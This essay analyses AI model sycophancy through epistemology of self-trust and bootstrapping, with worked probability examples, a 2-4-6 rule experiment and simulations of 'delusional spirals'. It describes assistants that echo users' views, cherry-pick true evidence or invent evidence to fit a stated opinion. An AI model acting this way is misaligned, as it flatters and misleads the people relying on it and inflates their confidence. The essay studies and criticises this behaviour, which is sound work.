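The argument that trusting an assistant sometimes amounts to trusting oneself concerns the assistant's verdict, meaning its yes or no to the question, and not the rest of the reply.

1. The user's stance fixes the assistant's verdict.
2. So the verdict carries no information about the question beyond what the stance already carried.
3. So a user who becomes more confident because of the verdict is counting their own opinion twice.
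4. So their added reliance is reliance on themselves, which they mistake for reliance on another.

Premise 1 has to be about the user's stance, because the output of nearly every tool depends on what the user puts into it. A thesaurus gives different synonyms for "frugal" and "lavish". But someone who looks up "frugal" thinking it means "wasteful" will find "thrifty" and discover their mistake, because the entry depends on the word and not on what they thought it meant.

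Most assistants echo only some of the time, so premise 1 is rarely strictly true. At an echo rate of 0.6, the assistant in the example agrees with the user on 864 of every 1,000 questions. Of those agreements, 600 are echoes, and the user is right in 70% of them. The other 264 come from the assistant's own judgement, and the user is right in about 95% of those. A user who relies on an agreement therefore has a 69% chance of relying on their own opinion and a 31% chance of getting a second one. The argument applies to most of this assistant's agreements, but the user can still be modestly more confident when it agrees, as worked out earlier.

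### What a reply can add to its verdict

If premise 1 is true of an assistant, the assistant is a non-discriminating reflector, and its verdict adds nothing to the opinion it reflects. Premise 2 follows, provided the user still knows their own opinion and has already taken it into account.

Someone who has forgotten when their boiler was serviced can learn from their own old diary that it was in January, because they had evidence when they wrote the entry that they have since lost. Foley therefore treats trust in one's past self as a separate question from trust in one's present self. If they remember writing the entry, and that memory is their only reason for thinking the service was in January, rereading it doesn't confirm the date. An assistant that kept notes of earlier conversations could be useful in the same way as the diary, by helping the user remember, but the user would be wrong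 to treat it as an independent source.

The way a reply is given can also be informative when its verdict isn't. Imagine a friend who praises every plan, but does so immediately for 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and hesitates first for the rest. Someone who knows this pattern and is 70% confident that their plan is good should become about 86% confident if the praise is immediate and 40% confident if the friend hesitates. An assistant's enthusiasm might also vary with the quality of the plan, but the user would need to know that it did to learn from it.

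More important, the assistant may give reasons for an echoed verdict, and the user may be able to check them. Suppose a tenant is 70% confident that their lease allows a cat. The assistant agrees, as it would have whatever the lease said, and points to a clause permitting small pets. Suppose also that 60% of leases that allow cats contain such a clause, as do 10% of leases that forbid cats in a separate clause. If the tenant reads the lease and finds the clause permitting small pets, they should multiply their odds by 6, which raises their confidence to about 93%.

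All of that rise comes from the clause. The assistant's "yes" adds nothing, and the tenant would be just as entitled to the rise if they had found the clause without help. The tenant still trusts their own eyes and understanding of English, but Foley and Zagzebski think nobody can avoid that kind of self-trust, and the lease could have proved the tenant wrong.

If the tenant can't check the clause, perhaps because they don't have the lease to hand, the citation is just another claim by the assistant, and its value depends on how often the assistant cites clauses that don't exist. Checking that a reason is true isn't always enough either. Batista and Griffiths argue that reasons chosen to fit a user's view can make the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Here the tenant should at least look for a clause about cats.

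An assistant that states the user's view better than the user did is a harder case. A user might write that cars are ruining the high street, and the assistant might reply that traffic is driving shoppers to the retail park and that shops would take more money if the council closed the street to cars. The new version makes more claims than the original, so it could be false in more ways. Unless the user has learned something new, they should be no more confident of it than of their original remark, even though they may feel that they meant it all along and that somebody intelligent has now confirmed it. The polished wording is not evidence if the assistant would have polished the opposite view equally well. The user has gained a claim they can test, for instance by finding out what happened to takings in a town that closed its main street to traffic.

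### Users who are right to trust themselves

A possible objection to premise 3 is that a reliable user deserves to be confident. The tax accountant from the first section, who is right 95% of the time, makes no mistake by staying 95% confident after their assistant agrees, even though they are relying entirely on themselves.

The mistake is to become any more confident. If the accountant takes the assistant for a separate adviser with the same record, they will be about 99.7% confident and expect one error in 362 answers, when the actual rate is one in 20. An accountant who believed that might reasonably stop checking their work, so the extra confidence could harm even someone with an excellent record.

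Some people trust themselves too little. *Virtuous and Vicious Intellectual Self-Trust* (Tanesini, 2019) contrasts timid, servile, and arrogant forms of self-trust with a healthy confidence. Suppose a timid user is right 90% of the time but feels only 70% sure of their answers. An assistant that echoes their answers raises their confidence to 90%, which happens to match their record.

A timid user whose confidence rises to the right level because a sycophantic assistant agrees with them is better off. But the same agreement would have made someone who felt 70% sure and was right only half the time even more overconfident. The timid user therefore reached the right figure by luck, whereas checking their own past answers would have given them a good reason to adopt it.

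### Whose reliability counts

The conclusion in step 4 may seem to misdescribe the user's state of mind. The user feels that they are trusting the assistant, not themselves, and they might well feel let down if they learned how it worked. By Zagzebski's definition they do trust it, since they assume it is reliable and rely on it.

That is correct as psychology, but step 4 is about whose reliability determines whether the user ends up with the truth. If the accountant is tired and makes twice as many errors, the assistant's verdicts will contain twice as many errors too. If a developer replaces the assistant with a far more knowledgeable one that echoes just as often, the verdicts will be no better. The user trusts the assistant, but whether that trust is well placed depends only on the user. In this sense, relying on the assistant's verdict amounts to trusting oneself.

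### Knowing that the assistant is a mirror

A user who knows that the assistant always echoes them can avoid mistaking its agreement for a second opinion. They know they are relying on themselves when they use it to draft a letter or rehearse an argument, much as a speaker does when practising in front of a mirror.

It is less clear how this user should treat the assistant's reasons. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, gives the analogy of a judge who knows that a prosecutor picks the evidence and still finds it persuasive. The judge isn't necessarily careless, because hand-picked evidence can be true and relevant. So a user who knows the assistant echoes them can ignore a bare verdict but can't safely ignore every reason given for it.

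A user who doesn't know that the assistant would have endorsed the opposite view just as readily may have done nothing unreasonable. They might have good grounds for thinking the assistant well informed, and their confidence might survive all the criticism they can think of. They would then be rational in Foley's sense, like the brain in the vat, but still overconfident. Unlike the brain in the vat, they can find out that the assistant would have agreed either way, and by their own standards they would then have to give up the extra confidence.

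Many users will fall between these two because they suspect, but aren't sure, that the assistant echoes them. Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time thinks it equally likely that the assistant always echoes and that it never does. The first time it agrees, they should become about 80% confident in their answer. They should also raise their probability that it always echoes from 50% to 60%, because an assistant that always echoes was certain to agree, while one that never echoes had only a 66% chance of agreeing. After ten agreements in a row on unrelated questions, that probability is about 98%, and an eleventh agreement should leave the user barely above 70% confident in that answer. For this user, a long run of agreement is mostly evidence about the assistant, not about their answers. A single disagreement would prove that the assistant doesn't always echo.

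### Sycophancy as a loss of disagreement

In recent philosophical work, Perry argues that researchers who test whether a model agrees with false statements miss a deeper harm, which is that a person whose assistant agrees with everything they say loses the benefits of disagreement. Perry lists inflated confidence among the results and calls the condition a "reinforcement bubble", extending the philosopher Nguyen's work on echo chambers. Humphreys (2025), in *Human-in-the-feedback-loop*, likewise compares sycophancy to bubbles that limit how far people can see beyond their own perspective. Humphreys also asks whether training on many people's combined preferences could give a model something like a collective intellectual vice, even if the model isn't an agent.

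Zagzebski's account helps explain why the loss would be serious. If dissonance is how people discover their errors, they need sources that can produce it, and Zagzebski observes that responses from outside a community are what most commonly reveal its biases. Zagzebski discusses a father who can't believe that his son has died in a war. To go on believing that his son is alive, he has to keep finding fault with sources he has always trusted. A user who took their questions only to an echoing assistant wouldn't have to do this, because nothing would contradict them.

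The best reply is to compare the assistant with what the user would otherwise have had. An echoing assistant does deprive users of warnings that an honest one would give. But many of them would otherwise have asked nobody, and so would have heard no disagreement anyway. If they have friends and colleagues who disagree, they can still turn to those people. Other people aren't always frank either. In a letter to *Science* quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University warns that human responses may be a poor baseline for judging assistants because humans are likely to be sycophantic too.

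This reply works for users who know that the assistant only echoes them. It is much weaker for those who don't, because they can mistake the echo for independent evidence that offsets a friend's disagreement. Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time asks a friend whose independent judgement is right 90% of the time, and the friend disagrees. The user's confidence in their original view should fall to about 21%. They then ask an assistant that always echoes them, and it agrees with that view. If they believe the assistant is as accurate and independent as the friend, the two opinions cancel out and their confidence returns to 70%, so they lose the benefit of the friend's disagreement.

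The reply also assumes that people will keep consulting their friends as much as before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It compares assistants designed to affirm users' views with neutral ones, and its title gives the main result. If talking to other people starts to feel like more effort, users may do it less, and then they really would lose the disagreement.

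## Testing an assistant against one's own opinions

People often test an assistant by asking it about a subject they already know. If its answers seem right, they start to trust it on other subjects too. But the answers that seem right to them are mostly the ones they would have given themselves, and an assistant that echoes its user will give those answers whether or not they are correct.

Philosophers call this kind of test bootstrapping, which means concluding that a source is reliable by checking it against its own output or something that depends on it. Much of their work on bootstrapping draws on an example about a petrol gauge.

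### Roxanne's petrol gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced the story of Roxanne in 2000. She believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, although she has never found out whether it works. One morning she sees that it reads full, so she believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge is right today. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again concludes that the gauge is right. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), David James Barnett (not the Zach Barnett of the exam cases) has her do this for ten days. By then she has judged the gauge right every time, so she concludes that it is reliable.

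The gauge works, but Roxanne has no more reason to think so than when she started, because she has never looked in the tank. Vogel meant the story as an objection to reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge, deduction and generalising from a long record are all reliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that she is justified at every step, including the last.

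Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* supposes that Roxanne knows her gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading, rather than ten days of them, would then be enough for her to conclude that it is always right.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the difficulty arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory that lets a source justify a belief before the person has established that the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge. Suppose someone sees that a table looks red and concludes that it is red. A red table can't be a white table under a red light, so they seem to have ruled out trick lighting without looking at the lamp. Similarly, a tenant who takes an assistant's word that their lease allows a cat could conclude that the assistant hasn't misread the lease. Such theories are popular. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* names nine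 philosophers who hold one, including Goldman.

### What is wrong with the test

Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has made a mistake, but it is surprisingly hard to say what the mistake is. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises the question of why people shouldn't use a method to certify itself if it really is a good one.

Titelbaum's answer starts from an old idea, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. A no-lose investigation breaks this rule. It is an inquiry into some claim that meets three conditions:

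1. Before the inquiry, the inquirer has no justification for the claim.
2. The inquirer knows in advance that the inquiry will not give them justification for denying it.
3. The inquirer knows in advance that, if the claim is true, the inquiry will give them justification for it.

Titelbaum illustrates this with a king of England who hears that a visiting Italian jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The rumour comes from an unreliable source, so the king orders Giacomo to entertain the court with tales of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true tales if he is a ladies' man and invent realistic ones if he isn't. The penalty for disobedience is death, and nobles who know the truth are there to expose him. Giacomo tells tales all evening, and they all happen to be true.

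The king has learned nothing about the rumour, since he would have heard convincing tales either way. But if a theory allowed him to believe each tale, he could then infer that the rumour is true. Titelbaum thinks any theory with this result must be mistaken.

The second and third conditions concern what the inquirer knows beforehand, which keeps the definition from covering too much. Someone who drills for oil where there is oil is bound to find it, but they don't know that when they start, so their search is fair. The first condition addresses Vogel's objection that people know they are conscious by a process that could never give the opposite result, and nothing seems wrong with that. Titelbaum replies that anyone able to run this inquiry already has justification for its conclusion.

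For degrees of confidence, the ban on no-lose investigations follows from Bayes' rule. A person's confidence before an inquiry has to equal the average of the confidences they might have after it, weighted by how likely each is, so an inquiry that can't lower their confidence can't raise it either. If the user is right 70% of the time and the assistant has an echo rate of 0.6, the assistant agrees 86.4% of the time, which raises the user's confidence to 77.8%, and disagrees 13.6% of the time, which lowers it to about 21%. The weighted average is 70%, the same as the user's initial confidence.

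Jonathan Weisberg offers a different diagnosis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains. Roxanne starts with premises about the gauge's readings, infers intermediate conclusions about the tank, and from those infers that the gauge is reliable. Weisberg calls the fault epistemic feedback, which occurs when the intermediate conclusions make the final one more probable than the premises do.

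Suppose Roxanne thinks it equally likely that the gauge works and that it shows one of four levels at random, and that her brother uses the car every day, so the tank is equally likely to be at any of the four levels. Any ten readings are then as probable from a random gauge as from a working one, so she should stay 50% confident that the gauge works. But if she takes each reading as the tank's true level, she counts ten matches out of ten, which a random gauge would produce about one time in a million. She becomes almost certain that the gauge works, even though her only evidence is the ten readings.

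Briesen points out in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* that this also answers Vogel's question of how Roxanne's reasoning could be unreliable as a whole if every step in it is reliable. If Weisberg is right, the fault is in the last step, where she generalises from her ten matches.

Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg forbids too much. They consider a blanket ban on this kind of reasoning unwarranted and unwelcome, and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop Roxanne. Ordinary reasoning does involve some feedback, as the encyclopedia defines it. Someone sees a light in a friend's window, infers that the friend is at home, and infers from this that the friend will answer the door. Suppose the friend is at home 95% of the time when the light is on, and answers 90% of the time when at home. The chance of an answer is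 then 85.5% given only the light, compared with 90% given that the friend is at home.

Nobody would call that bootstrapping, and the error is small. The person can avoid it by remembering at the second step that the friend might be out. If Roxanne had also remembered that the gauge might be random, she would have finished at 50%.

David Barnett thinks Roxanne's main mistake is not the circle but her belief on the first morning that the tank is full, which she bases on a gauge she has no reason to trust. If that belief were justified, it would be hard to fault her next step, since a full tank and a gauge reading full together entail that the gauge is right that day. If he is right, a user with no grounds for trusting an assistant shouldn't be persuaded by its first agreement or by any later one.

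James Van Cleve warned in 2003 that theories seem to lead to widespread scepticism if they forbid people to rely on a source until they have shown it to be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains why. To show that a source is reliable, a person has to know that some of what it delivers is true. They could learn this from a second source, but they would first have to show that the second source was reliable, and so on until they ran out of sources. Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, concludes that philosophers have three unattractive options. They can accept easy knowledge, accept scepticism, or deny that people always know the things they can see follow from what they already know.

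Van Cleve's warning has force for eyesight and memory, which nobody can test without using them, but much less for an assistant, whose answers a user can compare with a lease, a timetable or a colleague's opinion. Users can therefore refuse to count an assistant's answers as evidence of its own reliability without becoming sceptics about everything, and they have good reason to refuse. William Alston, who thought that circular arguments could sometimes justify trust in perception, admitted that one could defend a crystal ball in the same way, by saying that if it is reliable, its record will show that it is. People test sources to separate those that deserve trust from those that don't, and a circular test gives both kinds the same result.

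### Marking twenty answers

Roxanne's mistake was to check the gauge against beliefs about the tank that she had copied from it, so the two were bound to match. A user who grades an echoing assistant against their own answers has the same problem in reverse, because the assistant has copied the user.

Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time answers 20 yes/no questions. They tell an assistant each answer, ask what it thinks, and give it a mark whenever it agrees. An assistant that always echoes them gets 20 out of 20. An assistant that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees when both are right, which happens on 63% of questions, and when both are wrong, which happens on 3%. It gets 66% of the marks, or about 13 out of 20.

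The user will conclude that the echo is much better than the other assistant, when in fact the echo has answered about 14 questions correctly and the other assistant about 18. Asking more questions would only make the user surer of this wrong conclusion. Over 2,000 questions, the user would give the echo a score of 2,000 and the other assistant about 1,320.

| Echo rate | Average mark out of 20, by the user's answers | Average number actually correct |
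|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.2 | 14.6 | 17.2 |
| 0.4 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| 0.6 | 17.3 | 15.6 |
| 0.8 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

When the user grades the independent assistant against their own opinions, most of the marks it loses are for correct answers. It disagrees with the user on about 6.8 questions out of 20, and the user is wrong on 5.4 of those, which are the questions where they had the most to learn from the assistant.

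Allowing for one's own mistakes lowers both assistants' marks but still leaves the worse one ahead. A user who knows they are right only 70% of the time might give 0.7 of a mark for each agreement and 0.3 for each disagreement. The echo would then get 14 and the independent assistant about 11.3. The echo still wins because the user is ignoring where its answers came from.

The user would do better to ask what score a good assistant should get. Even an assistant that was always right would average only 14 out of 20 when marked against this user's answers, because it would disagree with all of their mistakes. It would score 20 only about once in 1,250 tests, so a perfect score, like the long run of agreement described earlier, should make the user suspect that the assistant is repeating their own opinions.

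Scoring an assistant against one's own answers can work if the assistant has no hint of what those answers are. If the user is right on 14 of 20 two-choice questions, an assistant that tossed a coin would average 10 out of 20, one that was right 90% of the time about 13, and a perfect one 14. These scores are close together but in the right order, which holds only if the user is right more than half the time. If the user were right on only 40% of the questions, a perfect assistant would score lower than one that tossed a coin.

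### Three conclusions from the same agreement

A user whose assistant keeps agreeing with them might conclude that a particular belief is right, that the assistant is reliable, or that they themselves are reliable. People easily move from one of these conclusions to another, but each needs different support.

A user can infer from an assistant's agreement that their belief is right without circularity if they have separate grounds for trusting the assistant and it doesn't always echo them. The test is strictly a no-lose investigation only at an echo rate of 1, when the assistant cannot disagree. At lower rates it can still object, but as the rate rises, objections become rarer and each agreement is weaker evidence.

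If a user's own answers are the standard, the claim "The assistant is reliable" is circular to the extent that the assistant echoes the user. Testing this claim, too, is strictly a no-lose investigation only at an echo rate of 1. But users don't usually demand a perfect record, and with any lower pass mark, the test becomes nearly impossible to fail at echo rates below 1. Suppose the user will call the assistant reliable if it agrees with them at least 80% of the time. In a long test, an assistant with an echo rate above 0.8 is almost certain to pass, even if it contradicts the user whenever it isn't echoing them. If it decides its non-echoed answers by tossing a coin, any echo rate above 0.6 is enough.

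Users might also take the assistant's agreement as evidence that they themselves are reliable. This inference has the same weakness, since at an echo rate of 0.6 the assistant from the example would agree 80% of the time with a user who was merely guessing. It also depends on the assistant being reliable. If users judged that by checking its answers against their own, their reasoning is circular at every echo rate, including 0.

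A user can also fix the result, even if the assistant never echoes them, by counting every agreement in their own favour and blaming every disagreement on the assistant's well-known tendency to make mistakes. They know in advance that their inquiry could support their opinion of themselves but never undermine it. The inquiry doesn't quite meet Titelbaum's third condition, because an independent assistant might fail to agree with a user who was right.

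### Why disagreement alone can't settle who is better

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows why one shouldn't score disagreements in one's own favour. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. Suppose the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever this happened. After a hundred such disagreements, the first friend would expect to have been right about 70 times and the second about 30 times. The first friend would then conclude that they were much the better judge, without ever having learned which horse won a race.

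Elga considers this absurd and infers that each friend should be only 50% confident of being right when they disagree. This holds even if one of them is the better judge, because they can't find that out by comparing their opinions. By a similar argument, a person shouldn't decide that their friend is the better judge just because they disagree.

People don't have to treat every adviser as an equal, though. For Elga, the weight a person gives each opinion should depend on how likely they would have thought each of them was to be right in circumstances like these, before working on the question. If a friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day is hot, a person can reasonably favor their own answer. Elga also discusses David Christensen's example of two people who divide the bill for a modest dinner, where one gets $28 and the other $280. The first can be fairly sure that the second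 has made a mistake, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong.

A user can sometimes reject an assistant's answer on their own authority, but they need a reason beyond the disagreement itself. In the test of 20 questions, about seven disagreements with the independent assistant show that the user and the assistant made about seven errors between them, but not who made them. To judge that, the user would need separate evidence of how often each of them is right.

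This may be harder to accept for someone who has never asked whether their assistant is reliable. Melchior argues elsewhere that bootstrapping can eventually persuade people who start out unaware of a source and its reliability. In experiments described later, people tend to trust agreeable assistants more.

### What an independent check needs

Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Titelbaum complains that writers on bootstrapping say very little about what makes a dipstick independent. We can be fairly specific about what makes a check on an assistant independent.

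A user can't find out whether an assistant is just echoing them by asking it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. In David Barnett's version, a traveller named Raymond visits an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer every question incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes. A knave would also say yes, and a fool might. The answer of an assistant that always echoes its user would be no more informative, because it would agree both with a user who wrote that it surely wasn't just agreeing with them and with one who wrote that it surely was.

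The user therefore needs to check the assistant against answers whose errors don't come from either of them. A lease, a railway timetable or a set of exam questions with published solutions would do. Melchior raises a difficulty for all such checks. Anyone who tests one thermometer with another can ask whether the second is accurate, and then whether both are wrong. No check removes this doubt entirely, but two thermometers can at least give different readings, and they are less likely to share a fault if different firms made them. A second assistant trained on much the same text is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistakes. It is weaker still if the user tells it their opinion.

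A bad result also has to be possible, and the user has to be able to recognise it. Titelbaum suggests this may be part of what makes a check independent. Before reading any answers, the user can write down how many errors would make them stop relying on the assistant, which makes it harder to blame the questions for a bad result afterwards.

Finally, the assistant shouldn't know the user's view, even if the user has a good set of outside answers to mark it against. Suppose the tax accountant, who is right 95% of the time, states a view on each of 200 questions and then marks the assistant by official solutions. An assistant that only echoes these views would get about 190 right, and the independent assistant, which is right 90% of the time, would get about 180, so the echo would again score higher. If the accountant has already revealed their views, they can still compare the assistants on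 the 10 or so questions they got wrong themselves. The echo will have got none of those right, and the independent assistant about nine.

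## How selected facts mislead a careful reasoner

A German newspaper reported a poll about the political leanings of ARD, a public broadcaster. It said that only half of those surveyed called ARD's programmes balanced and 22% thought they leaned left, but omitted the 19% who thought they leaned conservative. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) uses the report as an example of cherry-picking. A reader who saw only the first two figures would probably assume that most of ARD's critics find it left-wing, when they are almost evenly split.

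An assistant can also mislead its user with selected evidence, meaning facts or examples, possibly all true, chosen because they fit the user's stance. As with the tenant's lease, checking these facts one by one doesn't reveal what the assistant left out. Readers also tend to judge cherry-picking much less harshly than false statements, so a source that cherry-picks risks less of its credibility.

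How much a fact is worth as evidence depends on how it reached the user. Suppose 70% of a good restaurant's reviews are favourable, and 30% of a poor one's. If an assistant picks one review at random and it is favourable, the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 30, or about 2.3. If the assistant instead searches a hundred reviews for a favourable one, it will almost certainly find one whether the restaurant is good or poor. The ratio is then about 1, even if the user reads the same genuine review.

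### Why the average stays put while individuals grow surer

Batista and Griffiths worked out what happens to a user who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the assistant is selecting its examples. The user gives each hypothesis a probability and tells the assistant one of the hypotheses. An impartial assistant replies with an example drawn from the world, while a sycophantic one replies with the kind of example the user would expect if that hypothesis were true. The user assumes every example comes from the world, updates by Bayes' rule, and asks again.

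The user's beliefs move towards the truth with the impartial assistant. With the sycophantic one, each user becomes increasingly certain, yet the average confidence of many such users stays where it started, and it isn't obvious how both can be true.

Suppose 100 users are each 60% confident that a restaurant is good. The proof assumes that people state a hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so 60 of them write that the restaurant is good and 40 that it is poor. The assistant sends each user one review. The review is favourable for 70% of those who wrote "good" and 30% of those who wrote "poor", so 54 users get a favourable review (42 + 12) and 46 get an unfavourable one. A favourable review raises a user's confidence from 60% to 77.8%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 39.1%. The average confidence therefore stays at 60% (0.54 × 77.8% + 0.46 × 39.1%).

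This calculation did not depend on the restaurant's actual quality. An impartial assistant would have lowered the users' average confidence to about 51% if the restaurant was poor and raised it to about 66% if it was good.

The general proof takes only a few lines. Let p(h) be the user's probability for hypothesis h, p(d | h) the probability of example d if h is true, and p(d) the overall probability that the user gives to seeing d. After seeing d, the user's probability for h is p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d). To find the average, multiply this by the chance that the assistant sends d, and add up the results for every possible example:

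average = sum over d of [p(d | h) × p(h) ÷ p(d)] × chance of d

Users state hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs, and the assistant draws examples from whatever they state, so the chance of seeing example d is p(d). This cancels the p(d) in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the average belief in h after seeing an example is the sum of p(d | h) × p(h) over all possible examples. Given h, the probabilities of those examples add up to 1, so the average is still p(h). Users' average belief doesn't change because the assistant sends each kind of example exactly as often as they expected to see it.

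After ten reviews, the average confidence that the restaurant is good is still 60% across all 100 users, but hardly any individual user is near that figure. A typical user who wrote that the restaurant was good has read seven favourable reviews and three unfavourable ones, and should be about 98% confident that it is good. A typical user who wrote that it was poor has read three favourable reviews and seven unfavourable ones, and should be only about 5% confident that it is good. If the restaurant is poor, about 60 users are now wrongly confident that it is good. Every review they read could be genuine, because even a poor restaurant with a hundred reviews has about 30 favourable ones.

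Letting the users reconsider wouldn't prevent this. They could state a view before each review, again writing that the restaurant is good with a probability equal to their current confidence that it is. Those who happen to get favourable reviews early on would then write that it is good more often, which would bring them more favourable reviews.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions about the user. The first is that people state a view as often as their confidence in it implies, so someone who is 60% confident that a restaurant is good writes that it is good 60% of the time. That person might instead write this every time. If all 100 users did so, their average confidence would rise to 66% after one review and to almost 98% after ten typical ones, even if the restaurant was poor. The average may therefore not stay unchanged for real people, as it does in the proof.

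The second assumption is that the user believes the examples don't depend on what they wrote. A user who knew that the assistant was matching its reviews to their opinion would give each review a ratio of 1 and stay at 60%. The user in the proof applies Bayes' rule correctly but starts from a false belief about where the reviews came from.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Most people first guess a narrow rule, such as even numbers that rise by 2. The actual rule was only that all three numbers had to be even.

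In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. In each round after the first, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The researchers divided the participants into five groups. In the confirming group, the assistant chose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "rising by 2". In the disconfirming group, it chose sequences that broke the guess but fitted the rule, such as 2-8-14. The third group saw sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. In the fourth, the assistant had no instructions about how to choose sequences. In the fifth, it also had none, but the researchers told it to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever.

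| Group | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable chatbot | 11.8% | not given |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the unmodified chatbot. The chatbot's users also became slightly more confident in their guesses, although about 94% of them ended with a wrong guess. Their increase in confidence was statistically equivalent to the confirming group's, within bounds of about 11 points.

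If someone draws three even numbers below 100 at random, the numbers will rise by exactly 2 about once in 2,500 draws. A participant who thinks the assistant picks sequences at random from those the rule allows should therefore regard 8-10-12 as very strong evidence for "rising by 2". But the sequence is no evidence for that rule if the assistant picked it because the participant had just guessed "rising by 2".

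This also suggests why random sequences helped more than deliberately disconfirming ones. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "rising by 2" but not other narrow guesses, such as "rising even numbers" or "equal steps". A random sequence usually rules out several of these at once.

The evidence on discovery is weaker than it looks in the table. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the confirming group would find the rule less often than the disconfirming group. It did, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. The unmodified chatbot did 8.2 points worse than the disconfirming one, a difference that only just passed a one-sided test. The comparison with random sequences is much clearer, but it was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not registered it in advance as one of their main predictions. Each group had about 100 people, so 5.9% is about six people.

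More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People who were struggling may have been more likely to leave, which would make the random group look better at finding the rule than it was. Even if the same 16.1% were missing from the discovery figures and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%. If their confidence were counted as unchanged, the average fall would shrink from 57 points to about 48. Dropout therefore affects the size of these gaps but can't explain them.

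The low stakes are a more serious limitation. Participants earned $1.10 for a task that typically took five minutes, and few people care what the rule behind 2-4-6 is. Someone discussing their politics or health might be harder to persuade because they start with firmer opinions. But Batista and Griffiths think the effect could be stronger on such subjects, since developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence there.

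The experiment also does not show why the unmodified chatbot behaved as it did. It may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify that guess, or continued the pattern already in the conversation.

### A simulated conversation

The number-rule task lasted only three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum have modelled much longer conversations to try to explain how some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to chatbots. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) restates their model and repeats part of their simulation.

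The user is trying to decide between two answers, only one of which is true, and starts 50% confident in each. Suppose the question is whether a herbal tea improves sleep or disturbs it, and that it actually disturbs it. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as their current confidence implies.
2. The assistant privately sees two new pieces of evidence, such as how two people slept after drinking the tea. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
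3. The assistant reports one of them. With a probability called π, the sycophancy parameter, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, according to what they believe about the assistant.

The parameter π is like the echo rate, except that the assistant supports the user's opinion with a piece of evidence instead of repeating it. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every setting. They counted a catastrophic "delusional spiral" whenever a user became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

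They began with a naive user, who believes the assistant is impartial, and an assistant that could invent evidence when it was being sycophantic. This user gives every report a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, so their confidence in the false answer passes 99% once they have heard 12 more reports for it than for the true one. Spirals were very rare with an impartial assistant but happened in about 45% of conversations when π was 0.8. In Konigsberg's 50-round replication, the rate was 44.5% at that setting and 50.6% when π was 1. We would expect a rate near 50% at π = 1 because the assistant then ignores the evidence, and whichever answer the user happens to favour early on wins, as it did with the restaurant reviews.

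In the next set of simulations, the assistant could not invent anything and could only choose which of the two true pieces of evidence to report. This remedy made spirals less common, but they still increased with π, and the increase was statistically significant even at π = 0.1.

Suppose π is 1 and the user says, falsely, that the tea improves sleep. Each of the two people in the evidence has a 40% chance of supporting that claim, so in 64% of rounds at least one of them does, and the assistant reports that person. Every report is true, but most of them support the user's false opinion, so someone already convinced of it will tend to stay convinced.

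Restricting the assistant to true facts still helps people who haven't made up their minds. A user who states the true opinion hears support for it 84% of the time, and a user who states the false opinion hears support for the true one 36% of the time. A user who states each opinion half the time therefore hears the true answer supported in 60% of rounds, the same as with an impartial assistant. The assistant's selection works against users only once they start to favour the false answer.

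### What happens when the user is suspicious

The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises their estimate of π along with their opinion about the tea. If the assistant supports whatever they say, they should notice and start to discount its reports.

Suspicion made spirals much rarer at every value of π, even when the assistant could invent evidence. But spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. They became less common again once π reached about 0.6, so suspicious users spiralled less often with a very sycophantic assistant than with a mildly sycophantic one.

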